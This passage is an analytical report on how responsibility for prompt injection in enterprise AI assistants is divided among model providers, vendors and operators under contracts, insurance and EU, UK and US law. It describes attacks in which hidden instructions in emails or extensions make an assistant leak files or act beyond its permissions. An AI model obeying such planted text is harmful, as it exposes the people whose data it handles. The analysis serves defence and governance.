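Prompt injection also complicates the division of responsibility used in cloud computing, which separates the provider's infrastructure from what customers put into it. A customer's spreadsheet shouldn't be able to reprogram the provider's servers. A language model has no such boundary, so an email that an insurer gives it can change what it does. The attack exploits a weakness in the vendor's part of the system through input the customer supplied.

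### The AI versions

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed extending the cloud model to generative AI in July 2023. The large cloud companies now publish their own guidance, and they differ on how to divide the work of dealing with prompt injection.

AWS assigns responsibility most bluntly. In *Prompt injection security*, it tells customers of Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models, that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares this to SQL injection, where AWS provides a secure database and customers write safe queries.

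The comparison fails because, as David C said, prompts have no equivalent of parameterised queries. AWS advises customers to use such queries and to escape special characters, which can protect a database behind the model but won't stop an email in plain English from steering the model itself. AWS also recommends least privilege and offers optional filters, and both are useful. But it makes customers responsible for preventing something nobody can fully prevent, when they could reasonably accept a duty to limit the damage.

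Microsoft's guidance is less consistent. In its overview of AI responsibilities, Microsoft writes that the platform needs a safety system to filter harmful instructions, and that it has built such systems into its own services. Yet in its training material, it lists prompt injection among the risks that customers typically handle through input validation, access controls and monitoring, for both finished assistants and developer platforms. A company that buys Microsoft 365 Copilot can restrict which files Copilot reads, but apart from filtering its own mail, the company has little chance to validate what Microsoft's software passes to the model.

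Google divides the work of defending against prompt injection between itself and its customers. According to *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025), training gives the Gemini models a "baseline level of resilience" against common injection techniques. Customers can add a filtering service called Model Armor or use a second Gemini model to screen requests, and they must limit what their agents can do. However, in its published list of duties for the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud tells customers to secure and test their own applications but doesn't mention prompt injection, so customers have to infer that it is included.

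The most detailed division is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. It works through an attack in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
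- The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for the safeguards and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and preparing for incidents.

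CoSAI's version is fairer than AWS's because it makes the company that trains the model answer for it. But CoSAI departs from its own principle that each activity should have exactly one accountable party by marking many duties as shared and, for the most autonomous agents, making two suppliers jointly accountable. It also leaves penalties, liability and compensation to law and contract, so an operator could prove that its model provider was "accountable" under the framework and still receive no compensation.

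### Three ways to deploy the assistant

The insurer could buy a finished assistant, build one on a model it accesses through an API (a connection between programs), or download a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model itself. The table follows the general pattern of the published frameworks.

| Deployment | Supplier's duties | Operator's duties | Who can change the model |
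|---|---|---|---|
| Finished assistant | The model, standing instructions, tools, filters and approval screens | User accounts, settings, and which mailboxes and records the assistant can reach | The vendor or its model provider |
| Model through an API | The model, its hosting and basic filters | The rest of the application, including tools, permissions and approval steps | The model provider |
| Self-hosted weights | Documentation of the model | Everything above the rented hardware, including filters and logs | The operator, by further training |

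The supplier of a finished assistant is clearly responsible for the model's inability to separate instructions from data. The insurer can't retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or redesign how it handles email. CoSAI likewise gives the customer no duties at the model layer.

It is less clear who is responsible for the hostile email itself. For a finished assistant, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for documents that the software retrieves and the customer responsible for "user input". The vendor therefore seems to be responsible for the stranger's email if the assistant fetches it from the inbox, but the insurer is responsible if a claims handler pastes the same email into the chat window. The model may follow the hidden instruction in either case, so this distinction has little to do with who could have prevented the harm.

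When the insurer builds on an API, it gains some control. It could choose a design like CaMeL, keep payment tools away from the model and check every outgoing address. It still can't change the model, so the model provider should remain responsible for making the model more resistant to attacks and reporting how often they succeed. Microsoft comes close to this position for its own platform, where it says it shares responsibility with customers for the model's design, tuning and integration.

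The insurer often buys a finished assistant from a vendor that rents the model through an API. The insurer then has a contract with the vendor but not with the model provider. If the provider promises very little in its contract with the vendor, the vendor takes a large risk by promising the insurer more.

CoSAI contradicts itself about self-hosted models. It gives the operator "complete responsibility for model safety and security", but elsewhere it holds model providers accountable for a model's susceptibility to injection and for its built-in safeguards, even on infrastructure the customer runs. The contradiction disappears if ownership of the flaw is split into separate duties. The provider should still disclose the weakness, since it knows how it trained and tested the model. The provider can't update a copy on the insurer's machines, so the insurer has to reduce the risk there. An operator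 that downloads a model for free is also unlikely to get its provider to pay for a loss. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal in this deployment, as Gray Swan's result for Nvidia's downloadable model suggests.

### What the contracts promise

Three kinds of clause matter most to an operator that has suffered a loss. A warranty is a promise about the product, and the customer can claim if the promise is false. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain costs, usually those from an outsider's claim. A liability cap limits the total that one side can recover from the other.

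OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label shows how a safety notice can affect the division of responsibility. OpenAI offers the labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", outside the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. A developer who turns on network access in Codex sees a warning about prompt injection and, with the same click, gets a feature without those promises.

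The customer may lose indemnity as well as the warranty. OpenAI's *Service Terms* class early-access features as Beta Services, which OpenAI supplies "as-is" and excludes from its indemnities. OpenAI specifically gives no warranty that content in these services will be secure. The help page doesn't use the term Beta Services, but it describes the labelled features as "early access", which suggests that these terms apply to them. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the *Service Terms* by reference, so a business doesn't have to sign them separately.

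How much an operator loses depends on what the standard warranty promised. Software vendors commonly warrant that a product will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation says that outsiders may be able to steer the assistant, an assistant that obeys an outsider is still working as described. The warning can therefore weaken a warranty claim even if the contract doesn't specifically exclude the flaw. This gives vendors a reason to disclose flaws, which is good for customers, but also to apply warnings too broadly and keep them for too long.

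It also matters who at the customer's company accepts the change. OpenAI tells "users" to turn on a labelled feature only if they understand the risks and are comfortable with them. If the insurer lets individual employees change that setting, a junior developer could alter the company's legal position without its lawyers knowing. The insurer should restrict such settings to administrators and record each one in its risk acceptance.

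Even for unlabelled features, the published terms leave much of the risk with the customer. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement makes customers responsible for all activities under their accounts, including those of people who use their applications. If a planted instruction makes the insurer's assistant send a file, the assistant does so under the insurer's account. Read literally, the clause makes the insurer responsible, even though nobody there wanted the file sent.

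A customer can recover from OpenAI at most what it paid in the past twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary that no person had checked. Suppose the insurer pays $60,000 a year for its assistant. Under such a cap, it could recover the full cost of a $50,000 leak if it could show that OpenAI had broken a promise. The cap doesn't rise with the loss, so if the whole customer database leaked, at a cost of $20 million, the insurer could recover at most $60,000, or 0.3% of its loss.

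The indemnities that AI vendors advertise mostly cover intellectual property claims rather than security failures. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others in offering business customers this protection. If a publisher sues the insurer because the assistant's output copied a book, the vendor will defend the case, subject to exceptions. Curry and Beanish describe Google's indemnity in the same terms, as does the automated summary of Anthropic's in ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*. A policyholder whose medical records reach a stranger has a privacy claim, so these indemnities would not help the insurer.

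Contracts also include duties to protect data, but it is unclear how these duties apply to prompt injection. Google's data processing addendum, for example, commits the company to processing customer data only according to the customer's agreement and instructions, as Curry and Beanish explain. A hidden instruction in an email isn't the customer's, but the model treats it as if it were, and the software carries it out with permissions the customer granted. Google could therefore argue that it followed instructions it received through the customer's account. A contract could remove this doubt by stating that text from outsiders never counts as an instruction from the customer.

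An operator should also consider what happens if the service stops after an attack. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, another automated summary, the terms that took effect in June 2025 let Anthropic suspend access without liability for the suspension. Suspension may well be the right response to an attack still under way, but the insurer would then have to pay its staff to handle claims by hand.

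These are all standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate better ones. Some statutory duties also apply whatever the contract says. But in *Prompt Injection*, a note from the law firm Foley & Lardner, Millendorf (2026) considers it unclear whether failing to test for injection would lead to a claim for negligence, product liability or something else. Until that is settled, operators have good reason to get specific promises in writing.

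### Whether insurance fills the gap

An operator that can't recover a loss from its vendor may try to insure against it. Google Cloud runs a scheme for this, the Risk Protection Program, with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, and still describes it as a preview. Customers can send the insurers data about the security of their cloud systems and receive a quote for cyber insurance.

Such data should be good for finding an unprotected storage folder, but it may be of little use for assessing prompt injection. An email could make the insurer's assistant misuse its permissions even if they were exactly the ones its managers intended.

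Before relying on a cyber policy, the insurer should get written answers to several questions:

- Does the policy cover a leak in which nobody broke in, and the company's own assistant sent the file using valid credentials?
- Does it exclude losses that AI systems cause?
- Does it exclude flaws that the company knew about and hadn't patched? Prompt injection has no patch, so this exclusion could apply for as long as the company uses the assistant, and its own risk acceptance record would prove that it knew.
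- Does it require particular safeguards, such as human approval of outgoing messages? If so, a vendor's update that reduces the number of approval prompts could put the company in breach of its policy.

Underwriters have good reason to be cautious here. They can cover separate losses because only a few customers suffer one in any given year. But attackers can reuse an email that works on one customer against many others, so hundreds of claims could arrive in the same week. An underwriter could respond by excluding such losses or setting a low limit on payouts.

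### Who should bear the burden

The case for putting the burden on vendors is that they know most about the flaw, choose the default settings and serve all the customers at once. Suppose 2,000 companies use the same assistant, and the vendor could spend $500,000 to stop it from opening links to unknown sites unless a customer allows them. If each company had to build its own block for $5,000, protecting them all would cost $10 million, and some would never build one.

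Other precautions are a reason to hold the operator responsible instead. The insurer knows that a claims handler needs only the file for the open claim, so it can set a search limit in an afternoon. The vendor would have to guess the right limit for 2,000 businesses. Only the operator decides whether the assistant reads press releases or medical reports, and whether it drafts payments or makes them. If vendors paid for every loss, operators would have less reason to be careful, and careful operators would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones.

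These arguments show who should take each precaution, but not who should pay when both sides have done everything reasonable and an attack still succeeds. The vendor has the stronger case for leaving that loss with the operator if it has disclosed the weakness, reported how often attacks succeed and provided working controls. The vendor should pay if one of its controls doesn't work as promised, or if it kept quiet about a confirmed flaw, because an operator can't reasonably plan around a danger hidden from it.

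CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) collected widely differing views from security leaders on who is responsible for the risks LayerX reported in Claude Desktop. Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that users' configuration choices and their systems' existing controls set the security boundary. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, largely agreed. He argued that agents are meant to chain actions together, so the remedy is for companies to control how they deploy them, though he also wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries.

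Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released Desktop Extensions without one. This is a strong counterargument to the claim that nothing can be done. LayerX's Roy Paz told CSO Online that rival products from Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft ask for permission before going beyond what the user requested. LayerX sells browser security, and the article gives no details of Paz's tests, but other researchers could easily check his claim.

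Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, pointed out that a company's security team can restrict the desktop around the assistant but can't add permission controls that the assistant lacks. He compared this to putting ropes around a wrestling ring, which doesn't control what happens inside. He also doubted that any one vendor could solve the problem properly without an industry standard. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC held Anthropic responsible for the mistake but told companies to expect such mistakes from young software firms and prepare for them. His advice to operators is sensible, but it doesn't excuse the vendor.

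Paz complained to Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies need deep access to customers' data but don't see themselves as responsible if an attack exposes it. He called for a shared responsibility model that would make clear who secures each layer. The framework CoSAI published about three months later supports Paz's position more than Anthropic's, because it makes suppliers of agent software primarily responsible for sandboxing and for safety controls on tools, both of which LayerX found missing.

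Anthropic had stressed that the victim must have allowed the tools to run without prompts. On CoSAI's scale of autonomy, however, accountability moves towards the developer as the agent gains independence. A person who starts each action is mainly accountable for it, but the developer of a more independent agent must build limits that work without a person watching. Those limits become more important when a user switches off the prompts. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also calls for stronger controls as agents become more autonomous, but AWS addresses them to the organisation that deploys the agent. The insurer's assistant was in the matrix's third scope out of four when it could send email unsupervised, and moved down to the second when handlers began to approve each message.

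CoSAI's division of responsibility is the better one for an agent that someone else designed, because the user decides how much freedom to give the agent, but only the designer can build a limit into it. If Anthropic had followed the framework, it would probably have had to change the product in response to LayerX's report, though LayerX couldn't have enforced this because the framework is voluntary.

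### Consent to a risk of unknown size

Vendors' strongest argument for leaving losses with operators is that the operators agreed to the risk. An operator that turns on a feature with a warning label knows that attacks are possible, but it usually doesn't know how likely they are to succeed, and its decision may depend on that likelihood.

Suppose again that the insurer receives 200 hostile messages a year and that each leak costs $50,000. Suppose also that the assistant saves $150,000 a year in staff time. The right decision depends on the chance that one message succeeds:

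| Chance of success per message | Expected annual loss | Result after the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $140,000 better off |
| 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 better off |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $850,000 worse off |

The label "Elevated Risk" alone fits every row. An insurer that accepted this label would know what kind of harm to expect but not whether the product was worth having.

A vendor can measure how often attacks succeed against its product in stated conditions. It can't supply the expected loss, because it doesn't know how many attackers the insurer will face or what a leaked file would cost, but the insurer can estimate those. OpenAI already publishes attack success rates in its system cards, and it could put a comparable figure beside each feature's label.

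People can also give valid consent to a risk that nobody has measured, as patients do in the first trials of a new drug. But the doctors in those trials aren't withholding a better estimate. Consent is much weaker when the vendor has tested the risk and users see only the warning.

The insurer needs the vendor's attack success rates only for harms that ordinary software does not make impossible, such as false summaries.

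### Terms worth asking for

An enterprise customer can use the contract to obtain the information and controls that the standard terms don't promise.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of open flaws | Prompt written notice of every confirmed flaw that affects the product, with any workaround. This includes reports that the vendor closes as intended behaviour or as outside its threat model. |
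| Measured rates | Attack success rates per attempt and per scenario for the product as delivered, against an attacker who adapts. The vendor repeats the test for each new model. |
| Safe defaults | Risky tools stay off until an administrator turns them on, and the vendor gives notice before it changes a security setting. |
| Logs and testing | Records of each tool call, its destination and any approval, and permission to attack the customer's own installation in tests. |
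| Help after an attack | A named contact, a deadline for the first response and a duty to preserve evidence. |
| Compensation | A higher liability cap for leaked data, and an indemnity if a control that the vendor promised fails. |
| Exit | The right to leave with a refund and a copy of the data if the vendor removes a safeguard or leaves a serious new flaw open. |

CoSAI's guidance is a useful starting point for customers' requests for evidence. It recommends obtaining a model provider's model cards (documents that describe a model's tests and limits) and the results of attacks by the provider's own testers. It also recommends asking suppliers of agents for documentation of how the agent behaves and how a person can stop it. A general security certificate such as SOC 2, which CoSAI also lists, doesn't show how often an email can steer the assistant.

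Customers need notice of changed settings because a vendor can alter their duties after the contract begins, and they cannot manage a setting they do not know exists. Securosis, a security research firm, accepted that AWS could make customers responsible for data retention in Bedrock, but criticised the company for doing so without warning.

The exit right needs to state what happens to fees and spending commitments. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's fees are non-refundable by default, and customers are bound by any minimum spending commitment. Without explicit terms, an insurer that had committed to two years could decide that the assistant was too dangerous to use and still have to pay for it.

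A small insurer probably can't persuade a large AI company to rewrite its standard terms, but it can send the list to several vendors before signing and compare their answers. Notice and logs should be the easiest terms to obtain, since they require little of the vendor. If a vendor refuses to disclose confirmed flaws, the insurer also learns something about how that vendor may behave later.

An indemnity for every prompt injection will be the hardest to get, because one successful attack email could lead to claims from all the vendor's customers. It is more realistic for the vendor to agree to pay if its search limit lets the assistant open another customer's file, but not if the assistant writes a false summary. The vendor can test and repair the search limit, but it can't promise that text from a stranger will never mislead the model.

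## What the law requires of vendors and operators

The insurer's policyholders have no contract with the AI vendor, so a liability cap agreed between the two companies doesn't limit what policyholders can claim. Those claims depend on statutes and court decisions, some of which also bind the vendor and the insurer regardless of their contract. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for software that a vendor can patch, but prompt injection is a known weakness that companies can't remove, and they need to know what the law requires them to do about it.

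The main European rules take effect at different times.

| Law | When it applies | Main duty for a known flaw without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers | Reduce the risk as far as feasible and tell operators what remains |
| AI Act, model providers | Since 2 August 2025 | Document the model's limitations |
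| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Report attacks that exploit the flaw |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product rules | From 11 December 2027 | Sell no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities |
| Product Liability Directive | To products first supplied after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people for certain kinds of harm |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since May 2018 | Protect personal data in proportion to the risk and report leaks |
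| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Since January 2025 | Stay responsible for technology suppliers |

### The AI Act and acceptable risk

The AI Act addresses unfixed flaws most directly. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 9, the vendor must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", add controls for those it can't eliminate, and inform operators. It must then judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act therefore allows some risk to remain, but it sets no numerical limit, and the vendor is the first to judge how much is acceptable.

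Nobody knows how to make a model ignore every planted instruction, but a vendor can stop a coding agent from writing outside the user's project, which was the failure Mindgard reported in Antigravity. If a high-risk system had a similar flaw, its vendor couldn't excuse it under the feasibility test by citing the limits of language models.

Article 13 requires instructions that state the level of cybersecurity the vendor has tested and the operator can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. A bare label such as "Elevated Risk" would probably not be enough. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour, including through inputs designed to make the model err. That description fits prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. The vendor's measures must, where appropriate, detect and control such attacks as well as prevent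 them, so a vendor can comply without preventing every attack.

Article 26 requires operators to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities. The Act takes its definition of such a risk from product safety law, which counts only dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. A disclosed flaw alone would therefore not force an operator to suspend its use of the system.

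These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the first new date, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

The insurer's email assistant is probably not high-risk on either date. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, but not claims correspondence. If the insurer started using the assistant to help set health premiums, Article 25 would make it the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties in Articles 9, 13 and 15 for a model it can't change. The original vendor would normally have to supply information and technical access, unless it had expressly ruled out high-risk use. Steptoe's *EU AI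 Act Amendments Enter into Force* also notes this exception. An operator should check the vendor's terms for such a clause before giving an assistant new work.

Article 53 already requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The vendor of the insurer's assistant should therefore receive information about prompt injection from its model provider, but an operator that buys the finished product has no right to the same documents. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to do adversarial testing, mitigate risks and report incidents. The term refers to large-scale harm in the EU, so one leaked file wouldn't qualify, but an attack that worked on thousands of companies might. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

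### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. It binds the manufacturer, which for an AI product is the vendor. In July 2026 the European Commission published final guidance on the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects the authorities to refer to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

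According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the guidance treats installed software as in scope but generally excludes web applications that people use only through a browser. Online processing can also be in scope if an installed program relies on it. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's summary, gives three conditions: the processing is remote, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the processing software or had it designed.

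Claude Desktop and the ChatGPT Atlas browser probably meet all three conditions, since users install them and the same companies build the models that run remotely. A vendor that rents its model is in a different position, because a draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treated another company's finished online service like a component. The vendor would have to assess the risks from the rented model and deal with them in its own product.

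If the insurer's handlers open the assistant in a browser, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't apply. The NIS 2 Directive imposes security duties on medium-sized and large cloud companies, but it regulates how they run their services, not whether each product is fit for sale. If the same model leaked the same file, the rules that applied could therefore depend on whether the handlers had installed any software.

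### The bar on known exploitable vulnerabilities

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires products placed on the EU market to be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions".

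An assistant that sometimes obeys hidden text in an email seems to meet both definitions. The attacker needs only an email account, and vendors themselves publish how often such attacks succeed. Read literally, the prohibition would keep every such assistant off the market, and perhaps most modern processors too, because of Spectre. Lawmakers probably did not intend that. The prohibition applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", phrases that can be read in several ways.

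A vendor could argue that its safeguards make the flaw unexploitable. The Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* list compensating controls among the factors that determine whether a flaw is exploitable. Like the "not affected" status in a VEX notice, this argument works only for a harm that ordinary software blocks completely. It could cover the theft of another customer's file, but not false summaries.

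Alternatively, the vendor could claim that the requirement doesn't apply because it conflicts with the nature of the product. The FAQs allow this for some requirements if the vendor justifies it in writing and deals with the risk in other ways, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. Their example is a product that has to follow an outdated standard to work with other equipment. A claims assistant similarly has to read strangers' emails to do its job, but its vendor chose to connect the model to an inbox, whereas outside constraints force the old standard on the manufacturer. The vendor also can't limit the assistant to trusted correspondents.

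The guidance on timing helps less, because it suits a vendor with a patch a few weeks away but doesn't fit a flaw that no release is expected to fix. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) says a manufacturer may weigh the danger of a newly found vulnerability against legitimate reasons for a short delay, such as fixing several flaws together in a slightly later release. Cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's appetite for risk aren't sufficient reasons. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also lets manufacturers accept a risk for a defined period, with an owner and a review date, but expects them to track it until a release fixes it.

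The most sensible interpretation treats the model's weakness separately from the routes through the product. Before sale, vendors would have to close every route that ordinary software can close. The remaining weakness would be lawful if the risk was appropriate for the product's purpose. This would give the bar real force without banning the technology. However, the Commission's draft acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and no case can test the bar before it applies.

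On this view, several of the vendors' earlier answers would fail. Wiz's symbolic-link attack worked because approval prompts named the wrong file, and some vendors fixed this flaw within months. "The user granted permission" would also be a weak defence, because products must be secure by default and the FAQs tell manufacturers to consider how an average user would reasonably use a product, not just how they intended it to be used. A manufacturer may let users turn protections off, but must assess, treat and explain the resulting risks. LayerX's attack combined two extensions that a user might well install together, so a vendor would have to plan for that combination.

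A disclaimer wouldn't replace this work. Schutzwerk gives the example of a note telling customers to use a product only on trusted networks, which doesn't make up for missing authentication. Calling a feature "early access" might not help either, because the Act allows unfinished software to be supplied only for a limited testing period and with a visible sign that it doesn't comply. A feature that business customers use every day for a year would be hard to describe as a test.

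Older products are exempt from the bar until the vendor substantially modifies them after December 2027. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the intended purpose. An ordinary security update normally doesn't count as substantial, but giving an assistant a new tool for sending email could, even if the change takes only a few lines of code.

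### Telling users and reporting attacks

The CRA's disclosure rules are weaker than its bar on vulnerabilities might suggest. The duty in Annex I to publish details of a vulnerability starts only once a security update is available, so it never applies to a flaw that gets no update.

Two other duties partly fill this gap. From December 2027, the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. The Act treats a risk as significant only if an incident is highly likely and could have a severe effect, so a vendor with a low measured success rate might argue that it has nothing to declare. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to notify the authorities when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to inform affected users, including about steps they can take to reduce the risk.

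The first report is due within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. According to Schutzwerk, these deadlines run from the point when an initial assessment establishes exploitation with reasonable certainty. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available, so a vendor can finish the reporting process without fully fixing the flaw. The duty also covers products already on sale. According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the guidance, it applies even to flaws the manufacturer already knew about, if the manufacturer learns of their exploitation after the duty takes effect.

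A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't qualify. Schutzwerk reports that, according to Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, even a published exploit isn't enough without an observed attack. Most of the disclosures by LayerX, Wiz and Mindgard would therefore not have triggered a report. A vendor may also miss real attacks, because a hijacked assistant uses its normal tools and permissions. It is unclear whether a second criminal who uses different wording exploits a new vulnerability or the one the vendor has already reported.

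### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. EU countries apply it through national laws, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it online, so the Directive covers browser-based assistants that the CRA leaves out.

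A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its presentation, foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements. They must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the harm in question, though the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. The uncertainty over the standard the CRA sets therefore also affects compensation, because a claimant could rely on a breach of the CRA to have a defect presumed.

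The Directive's state-of-the-art defence applies only if scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Prompt injection is publicly known, and vendors warn about it themselves, so they can't use this defence just because nobody can completely fix prompt injection. A vendor could still cite the lack of a complete fix to argue that the product isn't defective, because the public can't expect complete immunity. That argument wouldn't excuse leaving open an attack route that rival products had closed.

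Freshfields explains that a manufacturer that still controls a product through updates after the sale also remains responsible for a defect caused by failing to supply a security update it could have supplied. An AI vendor could often have supplied a check on outgoing links, even though it couldn't have supplied a perfect model.

Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A consumer whose AI agent follows a planted instruction and deletes family photographs may have a claim. An insurer that spends $50,000 investigating a leak can't recover that money under the Directive, which leaves a business's own losses to contract and other national law. A policyholder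 whose data leaked usually has to rely on data protection law, because a breach of privacy alone isn't enough for a claim under the Directive.

### The operator's duty to answer for its suppliers

Under the GDPR, the insurer is the controller, because it decides why and how to process policyholders' data. The vendor will usually be its processor. The insurer must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and both must secure the data to a level appropriate to the risk. That level also depends on the state of the art and cost, so the law doesn't require perfect security. But medical files need strong protection, and the lack of a complete fix for the model doesn't justify letting an assistant open every file.

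The Court of Justice clarified this standard in December 2023 in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The controller also can't escape liability just because a criminal caused the leak. A victim's well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage. A record of tested settings is therefore valuable evidence for the insurer, while a record that the insurer knew about a danger and did nothing would help the claimant.

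DORA adds rules for most EU insurers and other financial companies. A firm that uses an outside technology service remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. Its contract must require the supplier to help during an incident, at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide audit rights and an exit plan. Detailed rules under DORA require the firm to check whether suppliers report at least critical vulnerabilities to it. A small insurer can therefore present a request for notice of open flaws as a regulatory need, which may persuade an AI vendor more than the insurer's purchasing power would.

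### The United Kingdom

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and the standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April. Under both, a developer that can't resolve a security threat must tell the operator, which must tell its users. The information should describe the risk, its possible effects and recommended actions. The code is voluntary, so nobody can fine a vendor for ignoring it, though a court might treat the code as evidence of what a careful company would do.

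Binding duties come mainly from the UK GDPR, which can apply directly to suppliers. In March 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced, a software company that acted as a processor for health and care organisations, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack in which criminals got in through an account without multi-factor authentication. The case didn't involve AI, and Advanced's mistake had a standard remedy. It is therefore a better precedent for an AI vendor that leaves an unnecessary route open to attackers than for one whose model writes a false summary despite sensible controls.

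### Deception and negligence in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI security flaws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A prominent, accurate warning helps a vendor defend against a deception claim. It also helps somewhat against an unfairness claim if customers can act on it, but not if the product has no safe setting.

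The Commission's 2013 case against the phone maker HTC America resembles the disputes over AI agents. HTC's preinstalled apps let other apps use permissions that the phone's owner had never granted them, a version of the confused deputy problem. The Commission also accused HTC of having no proper process for handling outsiders' vulnerability reports. The settlement required HTC to release patches and undergo independent security assessments for 20 years. Because HTC was able to fix its flaws, the case doesn't establish what a company owes when no patch exists.

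A securities case against the software company SolarWinds shows that a court can treat general warnings and specific promises differently. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the Securities and Exchange Commission's claims and found the company's general warnings to investors about cyberattacks adequate. He let a fraud claim proceed over a website statement describing the company's access controls and password practices. The Commission dropped the case in November 2025, before trial. By analogy, an AI vendor is safer saying that prompt injection may succeed than promising that its agent always asks before sending email.

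Negligence law asks whether a company took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

In the earlier calculation for the insurer, blocking automatic sending cost $8,000 a year in staff time and reduced the expected loss from $100,000 to $19,000. If the losses fell on policyholders, omitting an $8,000 precaution that prevents $81,000 of expected harm would look negligent. Failing to provide a perfect model isn't negligent under the formula, because no affordable precaution would provide one.

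Many American courts also don't allow a business customer to bring a negligence claim for purely financial losses against a company it has a contract with. No published American judgment appears to have settled who pays for a loss from a disclosed prompt injection flaw.

### A leak through the email assistant

Suppose the insurer is in the EU and its assistant is an installed program that the vendor first sold in September 2026. The vendor has sent a notice that describes prompt injection and recommends limiting record searches and requiring approval for messages to new addresses. The insurer hasn't applied either setting. At 9:00 on Monday 14 December 2026, the insurer's security team confirms that a stranger's email made the assistant send out a policyholder's medical file. The team tells the vendor at noon, and by 15:00 on Tuesday the vendor is reasonably certain that an attacker exploited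 its product.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, under the GDPR | Data protection authority | 9:00 on Thursday 17 December |
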